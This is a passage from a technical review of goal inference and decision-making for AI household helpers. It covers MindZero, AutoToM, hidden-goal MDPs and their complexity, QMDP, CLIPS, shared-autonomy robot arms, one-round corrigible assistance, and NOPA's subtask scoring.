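R = log *Z* − Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ ÷ (*w*ᵢ/*Z*))

The subtracted sum is never negative, and it is zero only when each *q*ᵢ equals *w*ᵢ/*Z*, the probability Bayes' rule gives if the listed goals are the only possible ones. The reward is then log *Z*, the highest it can be for that list. Listing goals that are both plausible and consistent with the person's actions raises *Z*, so the reward trains the model to choose good goals as well as to give them sensible probabilities.

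The formula counts repeated goals as separate goals, so an answer that repeats its best goal ten times gets a larger *Z* than one that lists ten different goals. The prompt's request for diverse goals discourages this repetition, but the formula does not.

### Who judges the explanations

The reward depends on how accurate the likelihood and prior scores are. In the grid-world task with coloured blocks, a planner calculates the likelihood, and every pair of blocks has the same prior. In the household task, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, supplies both scores. The household version therefore relies on the large model's estimates of what somebody with a given goal would do, whereas NOPA tests goals by running a planner. This could work for behaviour that a hand-built planner doesn't cover, but the small model can also learn the large model's mistakes. If the large model wrongly treats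 a certain walk as evidence of a certain chore, training rewards the small model for doing the same, and the data contains no true goal to correct the error.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had already used language models to score explanations in this way, but it does the work each time it produces an answer. A language model proposes a small set of hypotheses, estimates each probability used in the Bayesian calculation and removes the unlikely hypotheses. If the result is still too uncertain, the method can look further back in time. It can also add a hidden variable, such as where the person believes things are, if the gain in certainty outweighs the extra computation.

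All this takes many calls to the language model, and MindZero moves most of this work into training. On a set of household questions, with both methods using the same four-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues report 177.5 trillion operations for AutoToM and 13.1 trillion for MindZero. They considered AutoToM too slow to include in the assistance tests. However, MindZero's household helper borrows AutoToM's sequential Monte Carlo step, which carries a set of hypotheses from one moment to the next.

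### Cost, confidence and labelled goals

| | NOPA | MindZero in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in play | 20 after a draw, then fewer | 10 per answer |
| Confidence | Share of surviving particles | A probability for each goal |
| Check on the goals | Built-in planner, while helping | Large language model, during training |
| Training data | 6,000 or 300 episodes with known goals | 20 episodes without goals |
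| Main cost while helping with goal inference | 20 searches per draw | One pass through the model per answer |

The two studies measured computation in different units. NOPA's network is tiny, and most of its computation during inference comes from searching through simulated moves, so it needs more when the person is hard to predict. MindZero's computation depends on how much text the model processes and generates. Zhang and colleagues estimate two operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so 1,500 tokens take a model with four billion parameters about 12 trillion operations. Computation also grows with the length of the person's history, which they list as a limitation, whereas NOPA's network always compares two states. Training the household model took four H100 processors, and the large model that scored its answers needed another four.

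MindZero needs far fewer episodes than NOPA, but much of its knowledge comes from outside those episodes. Its language model and the model that scored it had already learned from ordinary text that, for example, forks go with plates. The prompt also names the possible chores, while NOPA's network has to learn from its episodes which objects belong together. The simulator assigns the goals, so labeling them takes no extra work. In a real home, somebody would have to ask people what they were doing or label recordings afterward, so not needing labels would be a larger advantage there.

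The written history may also help MindZero distinguish the helper's placements from the person's. Because the prompt lists the person's key actions separately from the contents of the apartment, a model could in principle infer that the person did not put a particular plate on the coffee table. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their model makes this inference.

MindZero can also express finer degrees of confidence than NOPA. It can give a goal a probability of 0.07, whereas NOPA with four particles left can only give it zero or 0.25. These finer probabilities may not be accurate, and neither study reports whether goals given a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. In the earlier example with the plate on the shelf, a helper that gave one table a probability of 0.75 when it should have been 0.5 would overestimate the expected saving more than fivefold.

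## Averaging over possible goals when choosing an action

A helper that has a probability for each possible goal can score every action under every goal and choose the action with the best average score. Suppose it gives goal A a probability of 0.6 and goal B 0.4. The table lists how many more steps the chore would take with each kind of help.

| What the helper does | If the goal is A | If the goal is B | Average |
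|---|---|---|---|
| Helps toward A | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| Helps toward B | 30 | 10 | 22 |
| Does a subtask that A and B share | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Helping toward A takes an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 steps, so a helper that commits to the more likely goal can expect 18 steps. A helper that hedges compares all four rows and picks a subtask that both goals share, such as fetching plates, because it has the lowest average, even though it isn't the best choice under either goal.

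If goal A has probability *p*, helping toward A takes an average of 10*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 20*p* steps. That is fewer than 14 only when *p* is above 0.8. When the evidence for A is that strong, a helper that hedges takes the same action as one that commits to A.

Averaging can also change the choice when the goals have no subtask in common. In the earlier example with three equally likely tables, a helper that averages would leave the plate alone, while one that commits to a single goal would move it. Averaging also prevents the earlier mistake of taking plates to the coffee table because that was the most likely single goal. A plate on the kitchen table is useful under all the kitchen goals, so averaging adds their probabilities together.

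Each row of the table is a whole course of action. A real helper chooses one action at a time, and what it sees the person do next should affect its later choices. Accounting for this makes the best choice much harder to compute.

### The hidden-goal model

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe a general form of the problem that they call a hidden-goal Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a finite set of goals, and separate lists of actions for the person and the helper. The helper's list normally includes doing nothing. The model also specifies how actions change the state, what rewards they bring, and how likely each goal is at the start.

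The last part of the model is the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action based only on the person's goal and the current state. The person doesn't have to act optimally. The person and the helper take turns. The helper sees everything except the goal, which stays fixed, and tries to earn the highest expected total reward. It can predict how the person will respond to its actions, but the person in the model never reasons about the helper.

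If the helper knew the person's goal, it would face an ordinary planning problem. There are 661 possible goals, so it faces one of 661 such problems but doesn't know which. A complete plan has to specify an action for every possible history, because the history contains the evidence about the goal.

Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best help is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a fully predictable result. The problem is to decide whether any helper policy can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves all cases of them in polynomial time.

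This result is surprising because planning with hidden information is usually easier when actions have predictable effects. For partially observed problems in general, predictable effects reduce the difficulty to NP-complete, a class that most computer scientists believe is easier. They don't reduce it when the hidden information is a person's goal, because the person can still behave randomly.

The proof turns a logical formula into an assistance problem. The formula consists of several clauses, and its variables alternate between "for every value" and "there is a value". Each clause is one possible goal. The person sets the "for every" variables by coin flips, and the helper sets the others. The helper earns 1 if the hidden clause ends up true and 0 if it ends up false. Its expected reward is 1 only if it can make every clause true however the coins fall, which is possible only if the whole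 formula is true. Any procedure for finding the best help would therefore also decide whether such formulas are true, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

In this construction, the person's actions give the helper no useful information about the goal until it is too late to act on it. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological. In a home, taking a fork out of the dishwasher already reveals a lot about the person's goal. Unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong, the proof rules out a fast method that solves every hidden-goal problem, but it doesn't show that typical household problems are this hard.

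### Help that the person can ignore

Fern and colleagues restricted the model to get a guarantee. In their helper-action Markov decision process, the helper has one matching action for each thing the person can do. The person receives a bonus of 1 if the helper performs the matching action just before the person acts. In one of their examples, a doorman in a grid of rooms opens a door just before the person wants to go through it.

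The restriction makes three assumptions:

- The person can pursue the goal competently without help.
- The person notices help that suits the goal and always uses it.
- Unhelpful actions never leave the person worse off than having no helper.

A doorman who opens the wrong door loses a chance to help, but the person can still open another door with the usual effort. Even so, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete if the world contains chance events. However, a simple rule performs almost as well as a helper that knows the person's goal.

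The rule keeps a list of the goals that the person's actions have not ruled out. For each possible offer of help, it adds up the initial probabilities of the listed goals that the offer would suit, then makes the offer with the largest total. Fern and colleagues call this the coarsened posterior heuristic because it records only whether a goal is still possible, not how strongly the person's actions support it. The rule is myopic, meaning that it considers only the next offer.

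Regret is the extra reward an oracle helper would have earned. The oracle's offers are always accepted, so here regret is simply the number of offers the person turns down. Write *I*(*g*) for the probability of goal *g* at the start. The theorem is that, in every helper-action problem, the rule's expected regret is no greater than the entropy of the initial goal distribution:

E[regret] ≤ −Σ *I*(*g*) log₂ *I*(*g*)

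The proof depends on every refusal removing at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose 12 goals are equally likely and the helper makes an offer that suits seven of them. A refusal rules out those seven, leaving at most five. If the best available offer suits only four goals, whatever the person does instead can also suit at most four, because otherwise the helper would have offered that. So at most four goals remain.

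After *n* refusals, the goals still on the list had a total initial probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal *g* is always among them, so its initial probability *I*(*g*) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and therefore *n* ≤ −log₂ *I*(*g*). Averaging this limit over all goals, weighted by their initial probabilities, gives the entropy.

The entropy is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, for 12 equally likely goals, and about 9.4 bits for all 661 goals in Online Watch-And-Help. When all goals are equally likely, the limit holds in each episode as well as on average. Since refusals come in whole numbers, the person would turn down at most 3 offers in the first case and 9 in the second, even if the chore took 100 steps.

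A more informative prior lowers the bound. If the five types of chore are equally likely, and so are the goals within each type, the entropy of the 661 goals is about 7.2 bits. Fern and colleagues also showed that using the wrong prior adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the bound, a measure of how far the assumed probabilities are from the true ones. A helper that treated all 661 goals as equally likely when the five types were equally likely would have a bound of 9.4 again, so using the wrong prior would add at most about 2.2 refusals on average.

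No rule can do much better in every case, because in some helper-action problems any helper must expect at least ½ log₂ n refusals, where n is the number of goals. The short-sighted rule is optimal if the person has only one acceptable action for each goal in each state. Household chores rarely meet that condition. Someone setting a table, for example, can start with either the forks or the plates.

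### Why homes break the guarantee

A wrong offer in the doorman problem loses at most one bonus, but a helper in a home moves things the person needs. If each mistake adds 8 steps, as in the earlier shelf example, nine mistakes would add 72 steps to the chore.

The limit of nine mistakes doesn't apply to household help either, because the proof requires an immediate answer after each offer. A household helper may spend five steps carrying a plate while the person is busy with the forks. The person neither accepts nor refuses the plate during that time, so the helper can make a second mistake before learning about the first. The simulated person may also fail to use good help, for example by setting off for a plate that the helper is about to bring.

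Opening a cabinet or the dishwasher is like opening a door for somebody. It saves the person a step if they need something inside, and they can ignore it otherwise. A helper could favour such actions while it is unsure of the goal, although they save much less than fetching and placing objects. Fern and colleagues had no comparable guarantee for the general hidden-goal model and used approximations instead.

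### QMDP

The main approximation is QMDP. For each possible goal, the helper works out how well each action would turn out if that goal were known from then on. It then averages over the goals:

cost(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*g* | *H*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) is the expected cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and helping perfectly toward goal *g* afterwards. The helper picks the action with the lowest cost. After the person's next action, it updates its belief and recalculates.

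The method needs one set of *Q* values per goal. This avoids planning over every possible history but still requires up to 661 plans in the household challenge. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, reduce computation by leaving out goals with a probability below 0.02. NOPA's subtask score is another practical approximation to this kind of average.

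QMDP evaluates each action as if the true goal would become known right after it, so it underestimates the delay caused by a wrong guess. Suppose the helper is holding a plate at the shelf, four metres from each table, and the probability of the kitchen table is 0.75. Delivering the plate to a known table takes 5 steps, four to walk and one to put it down. If the helper first steps toward the kitchen table, the total stays at 5 if the guess is right and rises to 7 if it is wrong, because the helper has to walk that metre back, giving an average of 5.5 steps.

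The helper could also spend one step asking which table the person wants, and the plate would then arrive after 6 steps in either case. QMDP estimates 5.5 steps for walking, so it chooses to walk. But if the person does nothing informative in the meantime, the helper will repeat this reasoning at every step and put the plate on the kitchen table. If that is the wrong table, it has to pick the plate up again, carry it 8 metres and put it down, which makes 15 steps in all. The true average for walking is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 = 7.5 steps, so asking would have been better.

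QMDP assigns no value to information because it assumes that the helper will learn the goal anyway, so it treats asking a question as a wasted step. A QMDP helper may do nothing when its belief is spread over many goals, but only because every other action has a lower average value, not because waiting could help it learn more. A planner that looks ahead to how its belief will change can value waiting or asking for the information gained.

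This blind spot matters less when people reveal their goals quickly. A person who takes out plates, then forks, then glasses shows the helper much of what it needs to know just by working. Fern and colleagues therefore expected short-sighted rules to do well in practice, and tested them with twelve computer science students.

### The doorman and the kitchen

In the doorman game, the player fetched an item such as wood or gold in a grid of 49 rooms, and had to open a door before each move. The helper could open one door in advance. With two versions of the averaging rule, players took 55% and 51% fewer actions than an optimal player without help. A helper that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Even a helper that knows the goal can't save 100%, partly because the player always opened the first door.

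The kitchen game is closer to household help, since the player couldn't ignore what the helper did. The game had eight recipes, with ingredients on two shelves. Only one shelf door could be open at a time, so a helper who opened the wrong one could get in the player's way. The helper could do everything the player could except pour ingredients into the bowl or put them back on the shelf. Fern and colleagues withheld pouring because it is irreversible. This also removed the worst mistakes a kitchen helper could make.

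The study compared two ways of estimating *Q*. QMDP assumes perfect help after the first action, while a rollout assumes the helper acts once and the person then finishes alone. QMDP reduced the number of actions players took by 54%, and rollouts reduced it by 64%. The helper that used rollouts also stepped in more readily, while the QMDP helper often waited until one recipe was much likelier than the rest.

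The two methods probably differ in boldness because they value doing nothing differently. QMDP assumes that a helper that waits one turn will help perfectly from the next turn on, so waiting appears to do little harm, while a rollout assumes that a helper that waits will never help at all. Neither assumption is true, but the rollout's led to better help in this kitchen. Like a rollout, the "doing nothing" row in the table at the start of this section assumes that the person finishes alone.

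Fern and colleagues measured savings by counting the players' own actions, so the savings are not speedups in the sense used by VirtualHome studies. In the kitchen, the helper could take several actions in a row before the player's next turn, so a player who took 64% fewer actions might not have finished 64% sooner.

In further tests, which used simulated players built from the recorded games, the helper looked further ahead before acting. In the doorman game, the deepest search raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each choice took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen game, the extra search made no significant difference. These tests favour the search, because the helper planned with the same model of behaviour that controlled the simulated player. The small gain suggests that QMDP lost little by ignoring the value of gathering information in these games, neither of which let the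 helper ask a question.

### Steering a robot arm

Averaging has also been useful on physical robots. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani and colleagues applied it to shared-control teleoperation, where a person steers a robot that adds movements of its own, and to teaming, where a person and a robot pursue their goals in the same workspace. Their method, hindsight optimisation, averages the costs of the best plans for each possible outcome. If the goal is the only unknown, this is equivalent to QMDP.

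Javdani and colleagues compared averaging over possible goals with methods that predict a goal first and assist only once the prediction is confident. Such a method may not reach that confidence until the person has nearly finished, leaving little to help with. They found that averaging let people reach their goals faster and with less steering. When people and the robot worked as a team, people also spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often.

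An arm reaching for one of two nearby objects can hedge with little extra movement. Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, and the arm is 60 centimetres from the point midway between them. Going straight to one cup is a path of about 60.8 centimetres. If the arm first moves 40 centimetres toward the midpoint and then turns to the right cup, the path is about 62.4 centimetres. The arm can therefore complete almost two thirds of its journey without knowing the goal, which adds less than 2 centimetres to the path. When the possible goals are two tables at opposite ends of an apartment, carrying a plate halfway toward each doesn't help. A household helper has to look for subtasks that the possible goals share, such as taking plates out of a cabinet, more than for shared directions of movement.

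A person steering a robot arm gives the robot new evidence about their goal with every movement of the controls, so QMDP's assumption that the goal will soon be known nearly holds. But a person in an apartment may walk ten steps without revealing which table they have in mind.

### Averaging compared with following one sampled goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2024 study directly compares averaging over possible goals with following a single goal, using the same beliefs for both. Their helper, CLIPS, watches the person act and also receives spoken instructions that may be ambiguous, such as "Can you get the forks and knives?", which doesn't specify a number. A language model estimates how likely a person with a given plan would be to use those words. CLIPS combines this estimate with the evidence from the person's actions, then chooses its own actions by QMDP.

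The tests covered 30 problems in a grid world and 25 household problems based on VirtualHome. In the grid world, the person wanted one of four gems, which were often behind locked doors. Each household problem had 6 to 12 possible goals, such as setting one to four places at a table, with or without cutlery and bowls. A simulated person worked alongside the helper and expected it to cooperate, but switched to working alone if the helper's actions stopped making sense as help.

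In an appendix, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare QMDP with a helper that picks one goal at random, weighted by probability, and follows the plan for that goal. The table shows average plan length relative to CLIPS with QMDP. Lower numbers are better.

| Evidence about the goal | Test | Averaging (QMDP) | One sampled goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions | Grid world | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Actions and instructions | Household | 1.00 | 1.22 |
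| Instructions only | Grid world | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| Instructions only | Household | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| Actions only | Grid world | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| Actions only | Household | 1.30 | 1.61 |

In the household problems with both kinds of evidence, following a sampled goal made plans 22% longer and raised the person's own costs by 33%. The rows with actions only are closest to a helper like NOPA, which receives no instructions. In those rows, averaging clearly did better in the household but not in the grid world, where sampling gave slightly shorter plans. That last difference is within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that averaging didn't help when the belief it relied on was poor.

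Averaging over goals can keep the helper from making a less likely goal unreachable, as one grid problem shows. The person asks the helper to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS assigns the highest probability to the blue gem as the goal, followed by the green one. The quickest route to the blue gem is through Door 2, but each key works only once, and using it there would put the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. QMDP opens Door 3 because its average includes the large penalty for making the green gem unreachable, even though that goal is less likely. The helper that samples a goal opens Door 2 about 66% of the time.

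The opposite happened in the one grid problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. The person's actions weren't a sensible way of reaching the true goal, so CLIPS gave a wrong one high probability. QMDP then gave the wrong help, while the sampling helper sometimes drew the true goal by chance and helped properly. One problem is little evidence of how often this happens, but in any problem, a true goal with almost no probability has almost no influence on the average.

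The comparison doesn't show how much averaging gains over committing to the most likely goal, since a sampled goal is wrong more often than the most likely one. Using the table at the start of this section, a helper that samples a goal works toward A 60% of the time and B 40%, so it averages 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 22 = 19.6 steps. A helper that commits to A averages 18 steps, and one that starts with the shared subtask averages 14. Part of the gap that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured would disappear if the sampling helper always chose the most likely goal instead.

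In some of these tests, continuing to update the belief about the person's goal mattered at least as much as averaging over goals. The figures above come from helpers whose belief stayed fixed once they began helping. When the QMDP helper that saw only actions kept updating its belief, its relative plan length fell from 1.68 to 1.15 in the grid world and from 1.30 to 1.03 in the household. Helpers with both kinds of evidence had little left to gain from updating, and in one household problem the updating helper and the simulated person kept reacting to each other without making progress.

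CLIPS infers the goal only from what the person does and says. If it also treated its own actions as evidence, it could become too passive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it might then take its idleness so far as part of the person's plan and infer that the person had a goal that needed no help.

### When one step is enough

QMDP's assumption that the goal will be known after one step is usually too optimistic. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of problems where this assumption is exactly right, provided the person chooses actions partly to inform the helper.

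In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will place the third, and the robot will place the fourth. The goal is either a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks on the side, or a tall shape, which needs one on the side and one on top, in either order. The robot initially assigns the low shape a probability of 0.25.

Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants the low shape will always place a block on the side, and someone who wants the tall shape will do so half the time. If the person places a block on the side, the probability of the low shape rises to

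0.25 × 1 ÷ (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes it. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the robot would have added one on the side, which also makes the tall shape, so the person has no way to get the low shape. This happens whenever the low shape's starting probability is below one third, and assuming a more rational person doesn't help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible here because the person can't correct its mistake in time.

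The person and the robot can avoid this problem by reasoning about each other. A person who wants the tall shape can start with the top block without any disadvantage, and doing so avoids confusion. If the robot expects people to do this, it can infer that someone who starts with a block on the side wants the low shape. The robot then knows the goal after one move, whatever it believed before, and the two of them do as well as if it had known from the start.

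Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works under two conditions. First, each goal must have at least one action that is best for signalling it, and no action may be best for two goals. Second, the person must lose no value by signalling this way. They call such problems action-separable. In these problems, one round of mutual reasoning gives the best possible strategy for the rest of the task, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of actions on each side.

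The proof applies to players who are perfectly rational, or nearly so. If the robot starts with a strong belief in the wrong shape and the person sometimes chooses carelessly, a single block may not be enough to correct that belief. The supporting evidence comes from calculations for the block example, not from tests with human players.

The household challenge can't meet the first condition at the outset, because an agent has 167 possible actions per step on average, too few to give each of the 661 goals its own action. The condition is easier to meet once the helper has narrowed down the chore. Since a table can be set in any order, a person could in principle show how many places they want by starting with a fork, a plate or a glass, if all three were equally close. But the person and the helper would have to arrive at the same code, and the planner that controls the simulated person chooses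 actions only to finish the chore.

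## Scoring subtasks by the time they are likely to save

NOPA scores subtasks, while QMDP scores single actions, such as one step toward the kitchen table, and needs a separate plan for every goal to do so. For each object placement that might be useful, NOPA's helping planner estimates how likely the chore is to require it and how many steps the person would save if the helper did it. The helper takes one action toward the placement with the best score, then rescores the placements. Puig and colleagues chose this shortcut because searching for the best full plan at every step takes a lot of computation.

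### Where the candidates come from

Most candidate placements come from the particles. Every placement in a particle's goal, such as a plate on the kitchen table, is a candidate. The particle's 15-step plan adds temporary placements, such as a plate in the person's hand. The planner then adds every placement that held when the episode began, such as a fork in the dishwasher, so that the helper can put back an object it didn't need to pick up.

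For each candidate *e*, the planner works out three quantities:

- *p*(*e*) is the probability that the person will need the placement. It equals the share of the current particles that contain *e*, either in the predicted plan or in the goal.
- *L*ₘ(*e*) is the number of steps the person would take to bring the placement about. The planner reads it off the predicted plans and uses the smallest number it finds in any particle. If a particle has the placement in its goal but not in its 15-step plan, that particle counts as 100 steps.
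- *L*ₕ(*e*) is the number of steps the helper would take. A tree search with this one placement as its goal gives the answer.

For a placement that held at the start of the episode, the planner ignores the particles and sets *p* to 1 and *L*ₘ to 0.

A search for one placement is smaller than a search for a whole chore. But the helper has to repeat it at every step for each candidate placement that isn't already satisfied, even when the particles haven't changed.

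### The score

The three quantities go into one formula:

*V*(*e*) = *w*₁ · *p* · max(*L*ₘ − *L*ₕ, 0) − *w*₂ · *L*ₕ − *w*₃ · Δ

The first term is the expected saving, which is the probability that the person needs the placement times the steps the helper would save. The second is the helper's own effort. In the third, Δ measures disturbance, which is how much the subtask would increase the home's distance from its starting state. A subtask that puts something back has a negative Δ and gains points.

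Puig and colleagues set *w*₁ and *w*₂ to 1. The disturbance weight appears as w_m in the formula but as w_d = 5 among the settings. These are almost certainly the same weight, since w_m is otherwise given no value. The paper defines the disturbance measure only as the difference between two states. The examples below assume that it counts displaced objects, so taking one object from its starting place carries a penalty of 5 points. If it counts each spatial relation that appears or disappears, the penalty for the same move would be 10.

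Suppose three quarters of the particles have a plate on the kitchen table, the person wouldn't get to it within 15 steps, and the helper could do it in 20. The score is 0.75 × (100 − 20) − 20 − 5 = 35.

### When the helper acts and when it stays idle

The formula has consequences that Puig and colleagues don't spell out. Those below are derivations from the published formula and settings, not measured results.

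The helper needs the option of doing nothing, so one candidate subtask is already complete, such as having a lamp where it stood at the start. Neither the person nor the helper needs to take any steps, and nothing changes, so this candidate scores exactly zero and its plan is empty. The helper therefore acts only when another candidate scores above zero.

Leave out the disturbance term for a moment. With both other weights at 1, the score is positive when

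*p* > *L*ₕ ÷ (*L*ₘ − *L*ₕ)

The table shows how sure the helper must be in four cases, first without the disturbance term and then with the penalty of 5 for displacing one object.

| Person's steps | Helper's steps | Break-even probability, no charge | Break-even probability, charge of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 45 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

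In the last row, the helper won't act even if it is certain, because the probability has to exceed 1.

Even when the helper is certain (*p* = 1) and there is no penalty, it acts only if *L*ₘ > 2*L*ₕ, meaning it needs less than half the person's time. Its steps count twice, once as a smaller saving and once as effort. If the person would place a plate in 30 steps and the helper could do it in 16, the helper stays idle even though it would save 14 steps. Speedup doesn't count the helper's effort, so the score makes the helper more cautious than the test requires.

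The third row can't occur with the published settings. The person's time is either at most 15 steps, when the placement appears in a predicted plan, or exactly 100, when it appears only in a goal. For a helper that is certain of a placement and needs 10 steps for it, the score is 5 − 10 − 5 = −10 if the person would make the placement at step 15, but 90 − 10 − 5 = 75 if the person would make it at step 16.

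This jump sensibly steers the helper toward work that the person won't reach for a while. *AssistanceZero* (2025) makes the general point that an assistant's actions should complement the user's instead of merely predicting or replacing them. But 100 is a constant rather than an estimate, so the score can overstate the time saved. If a helper spends 10 steps on something the person would have done at step 16, it saves 6 steps, but its score is 90.

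Taking the smallest time over the particles also has a drawback. Suppose all ten particles include a certain plate placement. In nine of them it falls beyond the 15-step prediction, and in one the person does it at step 12. The planner uses 12, so a helper that needs 10 steps gets a score of 2 − 10 − 5 = −13. Averaging the ten times would give 91.2 steps and a score of about 66. The minimum keeps the helper from racing the person to the same plate, but it also means a single particle can rule out a subtask that is worthwhile under the other nine, even if its plan arose by chance in the search. If the person's next action eliminates that particle, the score rises from −13 to 75.

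### How the score finds help that suits several goals

Like QMDP, the score adds up probability across goals, so a placement that many goals share can score highest even when no single goal is likely. The helper can also make a useful start when the goals involve different tables. Suppose six of ten particles have the plates on the kitchen table and four have them on the coffee table, and either delivery would take the helper 20 steps. With the charge for moving a plate, the kitchen table scores 0.6 × 80 − 25 = 23, and the coffee table scores 0.4 × 80 − 25 = 7. The helper picks the kitchen table, but it would walk to the cabinet and take a plate for either table. By the time the routes split, the person may have shown which table is right. This could explain why the helper in the earlier episode set off for a plate one step before the table became clear. Puig and colleagues don't report which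 candidate had the highest score at that point.

A robot can also hand an object to the person when it doesn't know where the object should go. In the opening example of Puig and colleagues' paper, a robot sees someone take two forks and infers that the person wants two place settings. It can't tell whether they belong on the dining table or the coffee table, so it hands the person two plates. In the score, each table might have a probability of 0.5, while a plate in the person's hand has a probability of 1 because it is part of the predicted plan for both tables.

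The advantage depends on timing. Suppose the helper is carrying a plate and could hand it over in 2 steps or put it on either table in 5. Without help, the person would pick up a plate at step 9 and set it down at step 14. The plate is already out of its cabinet, so assume no further disturbance penalty. Handing it over scores (9 − 2) − 2 = 5, and each table scores 0.5 × (14 − 5) − 5 = −0.5, so the helper hands over the plate.

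If the person would instead pick up the plate at step 9 but set it down only at step 18, the handover still scores 5. The table placements now fall outside the predicted plans, so they count as 100 steps away and each score 0.5 × 95 − 5 = 42.5. The helper therefore picks one of the tables at random and takes the plate there. A handover can never score more than 13, because temporary placements are at most 15 steps away and the helper needs at least one step. Under the published settings, a handover therefore scores highest mainly when the person was about to fetch the object and put it down anyway.

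Handing an object to the person can also help when the destination is known. In one episode, the person was standing next to the fridge. The helper handed over an apple, the person put it in the fridge, and the helper went to get other objects. This saved the helper the last part of the delivery, and the person hardly had to move.

### Putting things back

In another episode that Puig and colleagues describe, the helper was already holding a fork when the person put one on the table. The helper inferred that the chore needed no more forks and put its fork back where it had found it.

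The disturbance term makes this possible. Returning a fork saves the person nothing, so its score is 5 − *L*ₕ, which is positive only if the fork's original place is at most 4 steps away. If it is farther, standing still with the fork in hand scores better. Almost any useful errand also scores better than returning the fork, so the helper tidies up only when it has little else to do. With the disturbance weight at zero, returning an object never has a positive score. Puig and colleagues used this setting to make the version of NOPA without returns that they tested for comparison.

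Read literally, the published algorithm could lead the helper to undo the person's work. It treats returning any object to its starting place as a candidate subtask, without checking who moved the object or whether the goal requires it to be in its new place. If the person has taken a fork from the dishwasher and put it on a table two steps away, the helper could put it back in 4 steps for a score of 1, which is higher than the score for doing nothing. The written description mentions only objects that the helper itself has grabbed, so the program may include a restriction that the printed algorithm lacks.

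The disturbance penalty also applies to changes the person wants. Moving a plate to the kitchen table incurs the same 5-point penalty whether every particle includes that change or hardly any do. Multiplying the penalty by 1 − *p* would confine most of it to changes that the person probably doesn't want.

### What the score leaves out

The formula counts the time the helper saves the person when it guesses right but not the time the person loses when it guesses wrong. In the earlier example with three equally likely tables, the person loses 2 steps on average if the helper moves a plate from the shelf. A helper standing at the shelf needs 6 steps to grab the plate, carry it four metres and put it down. If the placement lies beyond the 15-step predictions, each table scores (100 − 6) ÷ 3 − 6 − 5, or about 20, so the helper moves the plate. It would stay idle if the score used the actual saving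 of 10 steps for a right guess and the loss of 8 for a wrong one.

The constant of 100 also makes the helper quick to change direction. Suppose it has carried a plate three of the four metres to the kitchen table, so it needs 2 more steps to deliver there and 8 to deliver to the coffee table. If each table has a probability of 0.5, the kitchen table scores 47 and the coffee table scores 38, because the kitchen table is now closer. But the coffee table takes the lead as soon as its probability passes 0.547. A new set of 20 particles that splits 11 to 9 in favour of the coffee table is enough to turn the helper around, even though that split is weak evidence.

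Because the planner considers one subtask at a time, it also misses the time it could save by combining errands. Suppose a distant cabinet holds a plate and a glass, each with a probability of 0.6, and delivering either one takes the helper 40 steps. Even without the disturbance charge, each scores 0.6 × 60 − 40 = −4, so the helper stays where it is. If it could carry both and deliver them within 42 steps, the trip would score 2 × 0.6 × 58 − 42, or about 28. The planner undervalues preparatory work for the same reason. It counts opening a closed cabinet entirely against the first trip, even if three later trips benefit.

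The score also ignores which placements go together. Suppose a plate and a glass belong on the same table, but the helper gives each of the two tables a probability of 0.5. Whether the helper puts both objects on one table or one on each, every placement has the same probability, so the scores differ only because of distance. If it keeps the objects together, half the time both are right, and otherwise the person has to make one trip to carry both across, for an average of half a trip. If it separates them, one is always on the wrong table, so the person always has to make a trip. Each particle holds a complete goal, including which objects belong together, but the planner discards that information when it reduces the particles to one probability per placement.

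All of these results depend on weights that Puig and colleagues chose by hand. They varied only the disturbance weight, which they set to zero for one comparison. When the person needs 100 steps and the helper needs 20, lowering the effort weight from 1 to 0.1 would reduce the break-even probability from 0.25 to 0.025, leaving out the disturbance penalty, so the helper would act on almost any possible goal. Good values probably vary from home to home. Somebody who dislikes finding things out of place would want a higher disturbance weight, and a robot with little battery left should use a higher effort weight.

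### Making the pie crust first

A subtask that suits every goal has an additional benefit if the helper expects to learn the goal later. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained this on the podcast TalkRL with an example from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a paper he wrote with Pedro Freire, Neel Alex and others.

A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot would probably guess wrong. But all three pies use the same crust, so the robot can make the crust while she is out and ask her which filling she wants when she gets home.

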